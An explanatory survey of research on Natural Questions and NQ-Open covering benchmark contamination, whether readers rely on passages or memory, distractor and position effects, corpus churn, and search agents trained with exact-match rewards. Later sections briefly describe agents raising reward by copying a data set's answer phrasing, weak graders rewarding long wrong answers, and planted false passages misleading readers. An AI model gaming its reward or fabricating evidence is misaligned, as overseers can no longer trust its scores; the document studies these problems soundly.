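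Large surveys of contamination also need careful reading because they don't always search for a benchmark's questions. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched web corpora for text from 24 benchmarks and found 40.1% of a sample of SQuAD heavily duplicated in one corpus, DCLM-baseline. For reading-comprehension tests such as SQuAD, they searched for the passages instead of the questions, so the figure mostly shows that Wikipedia paragraphs are widely copied on the web. Natural Questions was not among the 24 benchmarks. The method also looks for stretches of 50 characters, longer than many search queries, such as "who lives in the imperial palace in tokyo" (41 characters).

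*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) makes the same distinction for ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. The public pretraining data of OLMo, a family of open models, contain a large part of the Wikipedia text behind ANLI, but the test items themselves appear rarely. This overlap may not matter much for ANLI, because the model still has to reason about the two statements, but it matters far more for NQ-Open, where the Wikipedia text contains the answer.

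By 2025, models' prior knowledge of the facts had become a bigger problem than leaked questions for anyone using such data to compare retrievers. In *EnronQA*, Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that models can score above 60% on other popular retrieval benchmarks without retrieving anything, compared with under 5% on their own questions about private company emails. The gap is partly due to how they selected their questions, since they kept only those that two language models had failed to answer without the email. That filter does not affect the 60% figure. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar figure for widely used questions that require several documents, more than half of which language models answered without any.

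A model's own knowledge can hide differences between retrievers. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions from memory. With one retriever it answers 50% of the rest, and with a better one it answers 60% of the rest. The total scores are 60 + 20 = 80% and 60 + 24 = 84%, so a 10-point difference on the questions that need retrieval shrinks to 4 points overall.

*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* addresses leakage by keeping the structure of existing questions, replacing every entity with an invented one, and discarding any question that a model can still answer without documents. Correct answers then have to come from the retrieved text, apart from lucky guesses. The drawback is that the questions are no longer real search queries, which were the main attraction of Natural Questions.

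## Whether readers use the retrieved text or their own memory

A reader model can't have memorized answers about invented entities, so questions about them test how it uses the passage without help from memory. To test how the model responds when the passage contradicts an answer it has memorized, researchers can keep an ordinary question and change only the passage.

### Replacing the answer in the passage

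Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used Natural Questions to test whether readers rely on the retrieved text or their own memory. For a question about who the US fought in the First World War, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage describing the declaration of war on Germany, and the reader still answered "Germany".

To make the substitutions, a program selected questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place. It then replaced every mention of the answer in the annotated passage with a random answer of the same type from the data set. In samples of 80 to 100 passages, human graders found 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. They picked out the new answer in 82% of the altered passages, and the original answer in 91% of the originals.

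The reader was T5, which Longpre and colleagues had trained with one DPR passage per question. They kept only the questions it answered correctly with the original passage, then measured how often it went back to the old answer:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

On Natural Questions, the reader repeated the original answer 17% of the time and gave the substitute 47% of the time, for a ratio of 17 / (17 + 47), or 27%. The ratio excludes the remaining 36%, where the reader gave a third answer. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these third answers and found that nearly half were made up. Given a passage in which "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", the reader answered "the oiled bird".

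Larger readers relied more on memory. On questions whose answers occur in the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% for the T5 version with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for the one with 11 billion. Poor retrieval during training had a similar effect. When Longpre and colleagues trained readers on lower-ranked passages, which contain the answer less often, the readers repeated the original answer more. Readers trained on the annotated passages repeated it least.

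Annotated passages are expensive, so as a cheaper remedy Longpre and colleagues added passages to the training data in which the original answer had been replaced, and they treated the replacement as the correct answer. These additions were about a quarter of the size of the original training set.

| Questions | Memorisation ratio, before | Memorisation ratio, after | Exact match, before | Exact match, after |
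|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| Development questions, answer seen in training | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| Development questions, answer not seen | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| NewsQA (questions about news articles) | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

The exact match columns give scores on unaltered passages. The reader's score fell only on the training questions, probably because it had been answering some of them from memory. Its score rose by 7.1 points on questions with unseen answers, where memory was least useful. The ratio in the first column also shows that T5 was mainly remembering answers seen in training, at 27.1% for those answers and only 1.5% for the others.

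### Why readers of many passages behave differently

In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested FiD with up to 100 passages and RAG with up to five, and replaced the answer in every passage that mentioned it.

| Reader | Passages in training | Questions with the answer in that many passages | Passages at test time | Original answer | Substitute | Memorisation ratio |
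|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 1 | 48.5% | 1 | 10.1% | 61.1% | 14.1% |
| RAG | 5 | 62.5% | 5 | 11.6% | 63.7% | 15.3% |
| FiD | 5 | 72.9% | 5 | 2.7% | 53.1% | 4.8% |
| FiD | 100 | 88.7% | 1 | 1.1% | 71.3% | 1.5% |
| FiD | 100 | 88.7% | 100 | 2.4% | 64.5% | 3.6% |

The fourth row explains most of the disagreement. A FiD reader trained with 100 passages almost never answered from memory, even when given only one passage at test time. So the number of passages at test time matters less than what the reader learned in training. When a reader trains with one passage per question, that passage lacks the answer about half the time, and the reader can get those questions right only by recalling the answer. With 100 passages, it can nearly always copy the answer from the text. Longpre and colleagues had found the same effect when they varied the quality of the training passages, so the two studies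 agree on the cause.

Training with one passage doesn't explain the whole gap, because Chen and colleagues' one-passage FiD had a ratio of 14.1%, about half of the earlier 27%. The studies used different versions of Natural Questions, among other differences. Each row of the table also covers a different set of questions, because Chen and colleagues kept only questions with named-entity answers that the reader in that row had answered correctly. This removed 70–80% of the questions.

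Even without any substitution, FiD copied its answer word for word from the passages for 96.6% of development questions. When none of the 100 passages contained the correct answer, it still copied an answer from them 82.9% of the time. This is a sign that FiD relies on the text, but it is also a weakness, because a reader that had the correct answer in memory could have produced it instead.

Memory had more influence when the passages disagreed. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages mentioned the answer. When Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in a random half of those, FiD gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. The substitutes were random names, and FiD favoured the original less when the alternative was more plausible.

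FiD relied on a few passages for most of its answers. When Chen and colleagues changed every mention of the answer except those in the three passages that received the most attention, FiD still gave the original answer 69% of the time.

### Copying a name without checking the claim

Chen and colleagues also kept the answer but changed the sentence around it so that the passage no longer supported it. For a question about when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, they changed "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". Other edits changed the verb to "might win" or "will win", or replaced it with one generated by a language model, such as "lost".

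When the edits covered every sentence containing the original answer, FiD should have stopped giving it, but still did so 71% of the time after a negation and 84–87% of the time after the other edits. Memory is unlikely to be the main reason, because FiD gave the original answer only 2.4% of the time when the name no longer appeared in the passages. It seems to have selected a name or date of the right type near the right words, largely regardless of the sentence's meaning.

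So a low memorisation ratio in the substitution test shows only that the answer came from the text. The reader may have matched words without understanding the passage. The difference is hard to see in ordinary use, because most sentences that mention the Bills, the division and a year do state when the team won.

### Related and random distractors

Real search results contain many passages that are on the right topic but lack the answer. *The Power of Noise* measured how much these passages reduce language models' accuracy. It gave each model the annotated passage for an NQ-Open question and added either highly ranked passages without the answer or random Wikipedia passages. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 when the annotated passage came last, next to the question. An answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer.

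| Passages added | Related to the question | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% |

Adding a single related passage lowered the model's accuracy by 13.6 points. Distractors from ADORE, a retriever trained on hard negatives, lowered it by a similar amount. More surprisingly, accuracy was slightly higher with 14 random passages than with none. For the question "who owned the millennium falcon before han solo", Llama 2 answered "Han Solo" when it had only the right passage, but correctly answered "Lando Calrissian" when random passages came first. *The Power of Noise* concluded that adding random text to a prompt can improve accuracy.

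A replication did not support that conclusion. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the effect with the original settings, which included instructions to answer in at most five tokens or reply "NO-RES", and a 15-token output limit. They then removed both instructions, put the prompt in each model's usual chat format and raised the limit to 100 tokens.

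| Model | Original settings, no random passages | Original settings, 14 random | New settings, no random passages | New settings, 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

With the new settings, random passages slightly lowered every model's accuracy. Under the old settings, Llama 3 had the largest apparent gain, which came from broken output. With only the right passage, 73.6% of its responses contained placeholder text such as a row of underscores. Random passages made these placeholders less common, so accuracy rose even though the passages added no information.

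Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the related-distractor experiment only under the original settings, on Llama 2 and another older model. The distractors lowered accuracy by as much as before, but some of that drop may also come from the restrictive prompt. With 14 random passages, changing the settings raised Llama 2's accuracy by 18 points, more than a related distractor lowered it.

### Where the right passage appears

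*Lost in the Middle* kept the passages the same and changed their order. It used 2,655 NQ-Open questions whose long answer was a paragraph, and mixed that paragraph with retrieved passages that did not contain the answer. It also tested each model with no passages and with only the answer paragraph.

| Model | No passages | Right passage alone | First of 20 | Tenth of 20 | Last of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
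| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% | 75.8% | 53.8% | 63.2% |
| Claude 1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% | 59.9% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% | 53.7% | 52.2% | 56.3% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 83.4% | 68.6% | 55.3% | 55.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the right passage moved from first place to tenth, leaving it lower than with no passages. The other models were less sensitive to position, and two of them were affected far more by the distractors. Adding 19 distractors lowered MPT-30B-Instruct's accuracy by at least 25 points wherever the right passage was, while moving that passage changed it by less than 5 points. All the models did better when the distractors were random, but position still affected their accuracy.

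The position effect is now small for large models reading short English prompts. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sets of 20 documents, with the right one in one of five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. With 500 questions per position, a gap of two points could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points in Arabic. Models that reasoned at length before answering were affected less.

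This test was easier than the one in 2023 because Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random. Conflicting text was still a problem for DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from late 2025. On 65 questions, the model did better with extended reasoning than without it. Li and colleagues attributed 38% of these improvements to handling conflicting documents and 28% to picking out the relevant document.

Position still matters for smaller models and much longer prompts. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) trains six models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to reduce this effect, and suggests one reason a reader might learn to favour some positions. If training prompts list the distractors in retrieval order, with the most misleading first, the best strategy is to give less weight to the early positions. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed maths problems in prompts of 64,000 tokens.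 One model solved 94% of the problems at the end of the prompt and none in the middle, and another fell from 90% to 56%. Those prompts are several times longer than 100 Wikipedia passages, and solving a maths problem is a different task from finding a name.

The effect may also partly cancel out in a working retrieval system. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that a passage's position makes little difference in practice, because misleading passages also appear in the favoured positions.

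### A wrong answer in the conversation

The substitution results from 2021 and 2022 may not apply to current models, which are much larger and store many more facts. Chen and colleagues found low memorisation ratios but expected higher ones in models with much more stored knowledge.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) studied a related conflict between true passages and a false answer in the conversation. They asked four open models hard questions without any documents and collected the wrong answers. They then asked the same questions again with passages that contained the right answer. In some versions, the conversation also presented the model's wrong answer as something it had already said.

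Confidently stating the wrong answer lowered the accuracy of NVIDIA's Nemotron by 16.1 points, even though the passages were identical. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. On the questions that gpt-oss no longer got right, it refused to answer more often than it repeated the error.

These losses come from restating the earlier answer, since the model has the same facts in its weights with or without it. They therefore don't measure reliance on memory in the same way as a memorisation ratio. The practical problem for a chat system is similar, though, because the right passage may not be enough to correct a mistake the model has already made.

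### Controls that isolate what retrieval added

To separate what a model knew from what it found, an evaluation needs to run the same model on the same questions with no passages, with irrelevant passages and with the right passage alone. It also needs to check whether the passage that the model cites supports its answer. Here is an invented example for 100 questions:

| Condition | Correct answers |
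|---|---|
| Closed-book | 50 |
| Irrelevant passages | 46 |
| Retrieved passages | 70 |
| Retrieved passages, counting only answers that the cited passage supports | 58 |
| Right passage alone | 90 |

The model answers 50 questions correctly without retrieval and 70 with it. Given the right passage every time, it would answer 90, so retrieval achieved half of the possible gain. To explain the missing half, the experimenter can look separately at the questions for which the retriever found the right passage. Errors on those come mostly from the reader.

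The model answered four fewer questions correctly with irrelevant passages than with no passages. Testing with irrelevant passages shows whether a longer prompt changes the score by itself, and would have revealed the problem with Llama 3's placeholder text. But if this were the only baseline, the gain from retrieval would be 24, which overstates the benefit to someone who could have used the model without any passages.

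The support check found 12 correct answers without support. The model probably produced these from memory or by guessing, and a user who followed the citation couldn't confirm them. The model may also have been able to produce many of the 58 supported answers without retrieval, so they can't all be credited to it. A person or a model grader has to do this check, because a search for the answer string would count "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East" as support.

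The gain of 20 can also hide losses. Suppose the model answers 44 questions correctly both with and without retrieval, 26 only with it, and 6 only without it. Retrieval then helped on 26 questions and hurt on 6, which matters to someone choosing when to search.

The choice of irrelevant passages matters too. Pagadala and colleagues used passages that were on a similar topic to the useful ones and within 10% of their length, but lacked the answer. Across all prompts with these passages, Google's Gemma declined to answer 57.8% of the time and Nemotron 0.6%. An evaluation should count refusals separately, because two models could get the same low score on these prompts, one by refusing and the other by making up answers.

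### Answers that change with the corpus

A system's total score can also stay the same while its answers change. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) tested this with 400 questions from the NQ-Open test set. DeepSeek-V4 Flash answered each question using eight documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. It answered the questions first by searching one of the collection's seven parts, then again by searching all seven, with everything else kept the same.

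To allow for random variation in the model's answers, they asked each question twice with each collection. A second model judged whether two answers meant the same thing. They then subtracted the ordinary variation:

excess churn = disagreement between collections − disagreement within a collection

Answers disagreed 21.1% of the time between the two collections and 10.9% of the time within one, a difference of 10.25 points after rounding. Exact match fell by only 1.5 points. Out of 800 comparisons, 46 went from a match to a mismatch and 34 went the other way, so most of these changes cancelled out. In another 155, the answer changed but neither version matched the reference.

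For 40 of the 400 questions, the system consistently gave one answer with the small collection and a different one with the large collection. Its answer for the name of Darth Vader's Star Destroyer changed from the *Devastator* to the *Executor*, which is a different ship. Exact-match scores did not reflect 35 of these 40 changes, because none of the answers matched a reference. Some changes were improvements, such as one from "UNKNOWN" to the correct answer, the actress Polly Walker.

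Ning and Li also ran the closed-book control, in which the model gave a consistent answer without documents for 29 of the 40 questions. Eleven of those answers matched only the model's answer with the small collection, ten matched only its answer with the large one, and eight matched neither. So the larger collection did not consistently move the model towards its memory or away from it. Retrieval also did not raise the score here, since exact match was 17.6% without documents and 15.1% with the full collection.

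The size of the churn may be specific to this set-up. Ning and Li added the parts of the collection in one fixed order, used only DeepSeek models and did not have people check the semantic judgments, although an OpenAI model agreed with 95.7% of a sample. On TriviaQA, the excess was only 2.1 points. But anyone who updates a search index could run the same test, and a stable accuracy score does not guarantee that users will keep getting the same answers.

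### Whether a reader should follow a false passage

The memorisation ratio counts the substitute as the right answer, which makes sense if the passage stands for newer information. Updating the corpus doesn't help if the reader answers from memory instead. The reader should also follow a company's private documents, since they were not in its training data and it has no sound basis for contradicting them.

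The US did not fight Taiwan in the First World War, but a reader with a perfect memorisation ratio of zero would repeat the claim that it did, along with anything else planted in its corpus. Longpre and colleagues found some accidental protection against this. When they replaced a date or number with a name or place, the memorisation ratio was at least 83% on questions similar to those in training. This protection is weak because anyone trying to mislead a reader would choose a believable date, and the remedy of training on altered passages teaches the reader to accept such dates.

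Whether a reader should rely on the retrieved text or its memory depends on the fact and the source. A recent passage should usually override memory on who holds an office, but one odd sentence shouldn't override something that thousands of documents support. Substitution tests don't give the reader a date or source, so they can't show whether it has good reason to reject a passage or is just repeating answers from training. When half of the relevant passages support one answer and half support another, using memory to break the tie, as FiD did, is reasonable.

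Chen and colleagues suggest that a system should tell the user about the conflict or decline to give a single answer. They trained a separate classifier to detect conflicts, which worked well on the type it was trained on but poorly on others. Exact match does not reward either response. The most useful reply would be that the passage names Taiwan but the US actually fought Germany, and it would score zero whichever country was the reference answer.

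## Search agents trained with exact match as the reward

Since 2025, researchers have used exact match to train search agents as well as to score them. Search agents are language models that write their own search queries, read the results and decide when to answer. DPR and FiD instead search once, with the question itself as the query.

Early search agents relied on hand-written prompts or learned from recorded examples of good searches, as Lin, Wu and colleagues explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025). Such examples are expensive to collect, and *SAGE* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning does not require them. The model attempts a question, a program scores the final answer, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This method needs only questions with reference answers, which NQ-Open supplies.

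### How Search-R1 works

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, introduced a set-up that many later papers copy. Their agent works like this:

1. A prompt tells the model to reason first, to search if it lacks some knowledge, and to give its final answer without explanation.
2. The model writes out its reasoning, then a query between two markers.
3. A program runs the query and adds the top three passages to the text.
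4. The model continues from there, and either searches again or answers. It has a budget of four actions.
5. The program gives the attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is an exact match and 0 if it is not.

One question asks where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born. Search-R1 looked up the fragrance, found that the singer was Britney Spears, and then searched for her birthplace, which is McComb, Mississippi. It also looked up McComb, although it already had the answer. A model trained without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

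Training maximises the average reward, minus a small penalty for drifting away from the original model:

objective = average reward − β × difference from the original model

Jin and colleagues set β to 0.001. Nobody marks the individual searches as good or bad.

An attempt contains both the model's own words and Wikipedia passages. Jin and colleagues leave the passages out of the loss, so training changes only how likely the model is to write its own reasoning, queries and answers. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 48.0% on NQ-Open with this step and 38.8% without it.

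Search-R1 was trained on NQ-Open and HotpotQA, which together have 169,615 questions. It searches the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia as DPR, but with a newer dense retriever, E5. Its language models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Exact match on NQ-Open | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 10.6% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Closed-book, after reinforcement learning without search | 22.6% | 29.7% | 36.9% |
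| Plain retrieval (one search, no training) | 34.8% | 34.9% | 32.7% |
| Search-R1 | 40.6% | 48.0% | 48.6% |

At 7 billion parameters, Search-R1 beats plain retrieval by 13.1 points, but it was also trained on these kinds of questions. Such training can raise scores even without search, since reinforcement learning more than doubled the closed-book score (second row). Search-R1 beats that closed-book model, which was trained on the same questions, by 18.3 points.

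The score also depends heavily on the starting model and the training algorithm. Search-R1 trained with the PPO algorithm scored 48.0% when it started from the base version of Qwen2.5 and 39.3% when it started from the instruction-tuned version. With the GRPO algorithm, the base version scored 39.5% and the instruction-tuned version scored 42.9%.

FiD scored 51.4% in 2020 with about a ninth as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1. The two systems had different tasks and resources, so this doesn't mean that search agents are a step backwards. FiD read 100 passages per question, while Search-R1 reads about a dozen at most. FiD was trained to reproduce the reference answers of NQ-Open alone, while Search-R1 was trained with rewards on two data sets. FiD also can't search for Britney Spears's birthplace after finding that she is the singer. Both scores include the third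 of test questions that repeat a training question.

### What the reward teaches

Exact match has a larger effect as a reward than as a score, because training changes the model's behaviour to increase the reward. Another of Search-R1's questions asks for the title of Weezer's debut album. The agent found a passage about the band's "self-titled debut studio album", often called "The Blue Album", and answered "Weezer". That is the album's title, although the reward was 0 because the reference was "The Blue Album", and Jin and colleagues list the answer as a failure caused by misleading passages.

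GRPO shows most clearly what such a reward does in training. It makes several attempts at the same question and compares them:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the words the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model makes five attempts at the Weezer question, and two name the band's second album, *Pinkerton*.

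| Answer | Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Blue Album | 1 | 1 | +1.79 |
| Weezer | 2 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Pinkerton | 2 | 0 | −0.45 |

Training discourages the "Weezer" attempts, including the searches that found the right article, as much as it discourages the wrong ones. If all five attempts had answered "Weezer", every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the reward.

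An agent can therefore raise its reward by learning how a data set phrases its answers. Results from an agent that never trained on NQ-Open suggest that learning the phrasing matters more for NQ-Open than for six other data sets. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on questions they had constructed. On Natural Questions, the model had a token F1 of 42.0% but an exact match of only 24.2%, a gap of 17.8 points. On the other six data sets, the gap was between 8 and 12 points.

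The reward is also the same whether an answer comes from memory or from a passage. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can improve a model's recall of facts it already stores. Its results rely on grading by a model, but a comparison with human grades on 200 answers indicated that the improvement was real. Part of a search agent's increase in reward may therefore come from better recall, which doesn't help with facts that have changed.

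*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) looked for bad search habits in agents trained only with exact match. Across seven data sets, a 3-billion-parameter agent did not search at all, repeated a query, or wrote an invalid one in 23.4% of its attempts. The retrieved text contained the answer in 43.2% of these attempts, compared with 64.5% of the others. Part of that gap exists because an agent that doesn't search retrieves nothing, and part may exist because hard questions lead an agent to repeat queries. Even when a repeated or invalid query doesn't affect the answer, it wastes a search, and the exact-match reward does not directly penalize it.

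### When a more lenient score reverses the ranking

In *s3*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored search agents by exact match and by a more lenient measure, which accepts an answer if it contains a reference answer or if a language model judges that it does. All the systems in the table use 7-billion-parameter models, E5 and the 2018 Wikipedia. In the last two rows, an agent searches and an untrained Qwen2.5 model writes the answer.

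| System | NQ-Open, exact match | NQ-Open, lenient | HotpotQA, lenient | MuSiQue, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 4.4% | 37.3% | 28.1% | 10.6% |
| Plain retrieval | 5.8% | 62.1% | 46.6% | 13.0% |
| Search-R1 | 48.2% | 56.9% | 54.6% | 28.5% |
| Search-R1's passages, untrained reader | 8.1% | 61.3% | 58.6% | 27.6% |
| s3's passages, untrained reader | 7.2% | 66.1% | 59.0% | 23.9% |

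On NQ-Open, Search-R1 scores 42 points higher than plain retrieval by exact match but 5 points lower by the lenient score. The lenient score probably favours the longer answers from plain retrieval's untrained reader, but exact match clearly underrates that reader. Jin and colleagues reported 34.9% for plain retrieval with the same retriever, model family and number of passages, so the low score of 5.8% here must be largely due to answer format.

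Answer format doesn't affect the comparison between the second and fourth rows, because the same untrained reader writes both sets of answers. Search-R1 did learn to search, but that skill barely helps on NQ-Open, where its passages were no more useful to the reader than those from a single search. On datasets whose questions take several steps, its passages raised the reader's score by 12 points (HotpotQA) and more than doubled it (MuSiQue).

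The s3 agent in the last row learned from a different reward:

reward = lenient score with the agent's passages − lenient score with plain retrieval

Jiang and colleagues trained their search agent only on questions that plain retrieval had failed to answer, and kept the reader fixed. The agent doesn't write the answers, so it can't increase its reward by copying the data set's phrasing. It needed only 2,400 training questions and beat plain retrieval on NQ-Open by 4 points.

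### Rewards for finding evidence

Other researchers kept a single model for searching and answering but added to the reward. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R-Search*, have the agent write out the evidence it found before it answers. A second model from a different family then answers the question from that evidence:

reward = F1 of the agent's answer + F1 of the second model's answer + up to 0.4 for correct format

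A correct answer earns the agent a reward of 2.4 if its evidence leads the second model to the same answer, and 1.4 if the evidence leads the second model to a wrong one. This check is imperfect because the second model may be able to answer correctly without the evidence. F1 is more lenient than exact match, but "Weezer" still scores zero under F1.

DeSA, a method by Wang and colleagues, trains the agent in two stages. In the first, the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever the retrieved text contains a reference answer, regardless of what the agent then answers. In the second, the reward is exact match. With DeSA, 7.0% of the 3-billion-parameter agent's attempts had faulty searches, compared with 23.4% when it was trained on exact match alone. The first stage has to be short because, after about 50 steps, exact match fell sharply while the retrieval reward continued to rise.

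Huang and colleagues give credit to the search that found something new. Each training question comes with its intermediate steps and the passages that support them. "Which dynasty did the father of Burma's 1171–1174 monarch belong to?" has three steps: identifying the king, his father and the dynasty. A search that finds the passages for two of these steps covers two thirds of the evidence, and training adds credit to the words of that query. When they shuffled the credit among searches from different attempts, average F1 fell from 54.3% to 52.2%, so it matters which search receives the credit.

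The table compares each method with an agent that its developers trained on answer rewards alone.

| Method and model size | Measure | NQ-Open, answer reward only | NQ-Open, with the method | MuSiQue, answer reward only | MuSiQue, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Search, 3 billion | exact match | 34.4% | 35.2% | 24.4% | 25.8% |
| R-Search, 7 billion | exact match | 39.8% | 38.0% | 25.8% | 31.4% |
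| DeSA, 3 billion | exact match | 39.7% | 37.5% | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| DeSA, 7 billion | exact match | 42.9% | 46.8% | 16.1% | 19.7% |
| Retrieval credit, 4 billion | F1 | 42.0% | 43.4% | 24.9% | 28.8% |

All the methods helped on MuSiQue, but the results on NQ-Open are mixed. DeSA scored 46.8%, below the 48.0% that Search-R1 reached with exact match as its only reward, though Search-R1 also used a different training algorithm and starting model. Huang and colleagues used only 512 questions from Natural Questions, so the gain from retrieval credit there is too small to distinguish from chance. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, SuRe, an older method that needs no training, scored 42.0% on NQ-Open with the larger model and beat both agents.

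Retrieval credit also seems to help agents find evidence more than it helps them use it. On 1,200 constructed questions, the agent with retrieval credit found 32.0% of the evidence, compared with 27.5% for the agent without it. When both agents found the same share, they answered about equally well.

Rewards can also allow for questions with more than one correct answer. *A²Search* (2025) trains an agent to give several answers and scores the list by F1. It counts each distinct reference answer only once, so the agent can't raise its reward by listing the same answer in different words.

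A model grader could accept "Weezer", but *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a weak grader may also accept very long wrong answers, and that training with it as the reward would then encourage the model to write them. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) uses a grader only when exact match has failed, and tells it to reject answers that contain conflicting information.

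### Natural Questions beside harder tests

Exact match was still the typical reward for open-domain question answering in October 2026, according to *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026). *SEEDS* (2026), from the same month, trains on the same NQ-Open and HotpotQA questions as Search-R1. It adds a bonus for opening useful documents. Only text that the search program inserted counts towards the bonus, so the agent can't earn it by writing fake evidence. *ReSeek* (2025) gives comparability with earlier work as its reason for using exact match.

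Researchers now usually report NQ-Open results alongside results on six other tests. TriviaQA and PopQA, like NQ-Open, consist mostly of single-step questions, while HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle require several steps. Researchers also test agents built for the open web on browsing benchmarks such as OpenAI's BrowseComp, whose short answers are easy to check but very hard to find.

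Some training methods for these harder tasks no longer depend on Natural Questions. *QREF* (2026) uses the InfoSeek data set to train a model that rewrites an agent's queries, and rewards the model for search results that contain the required names and facts. *EG-GRPO* (2026) breaks the evidence for each question into separate claims and gives credit for each claim only the first time the agent finds it.

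NQ-Open can't replace the multi-step tests, because it leaves out questions whose answers were spread over several paragraphs. A second search on NQ-Open therefore helps mainly when the first one fails. For search agents, NQ-Open is more useful for checking that training on complex questions hasn't made them worse at simple ones. For example, the smaller DeSA agent's average over the seven tests rose by 2.7 points, while its NQ-Open score fell by 2.2.
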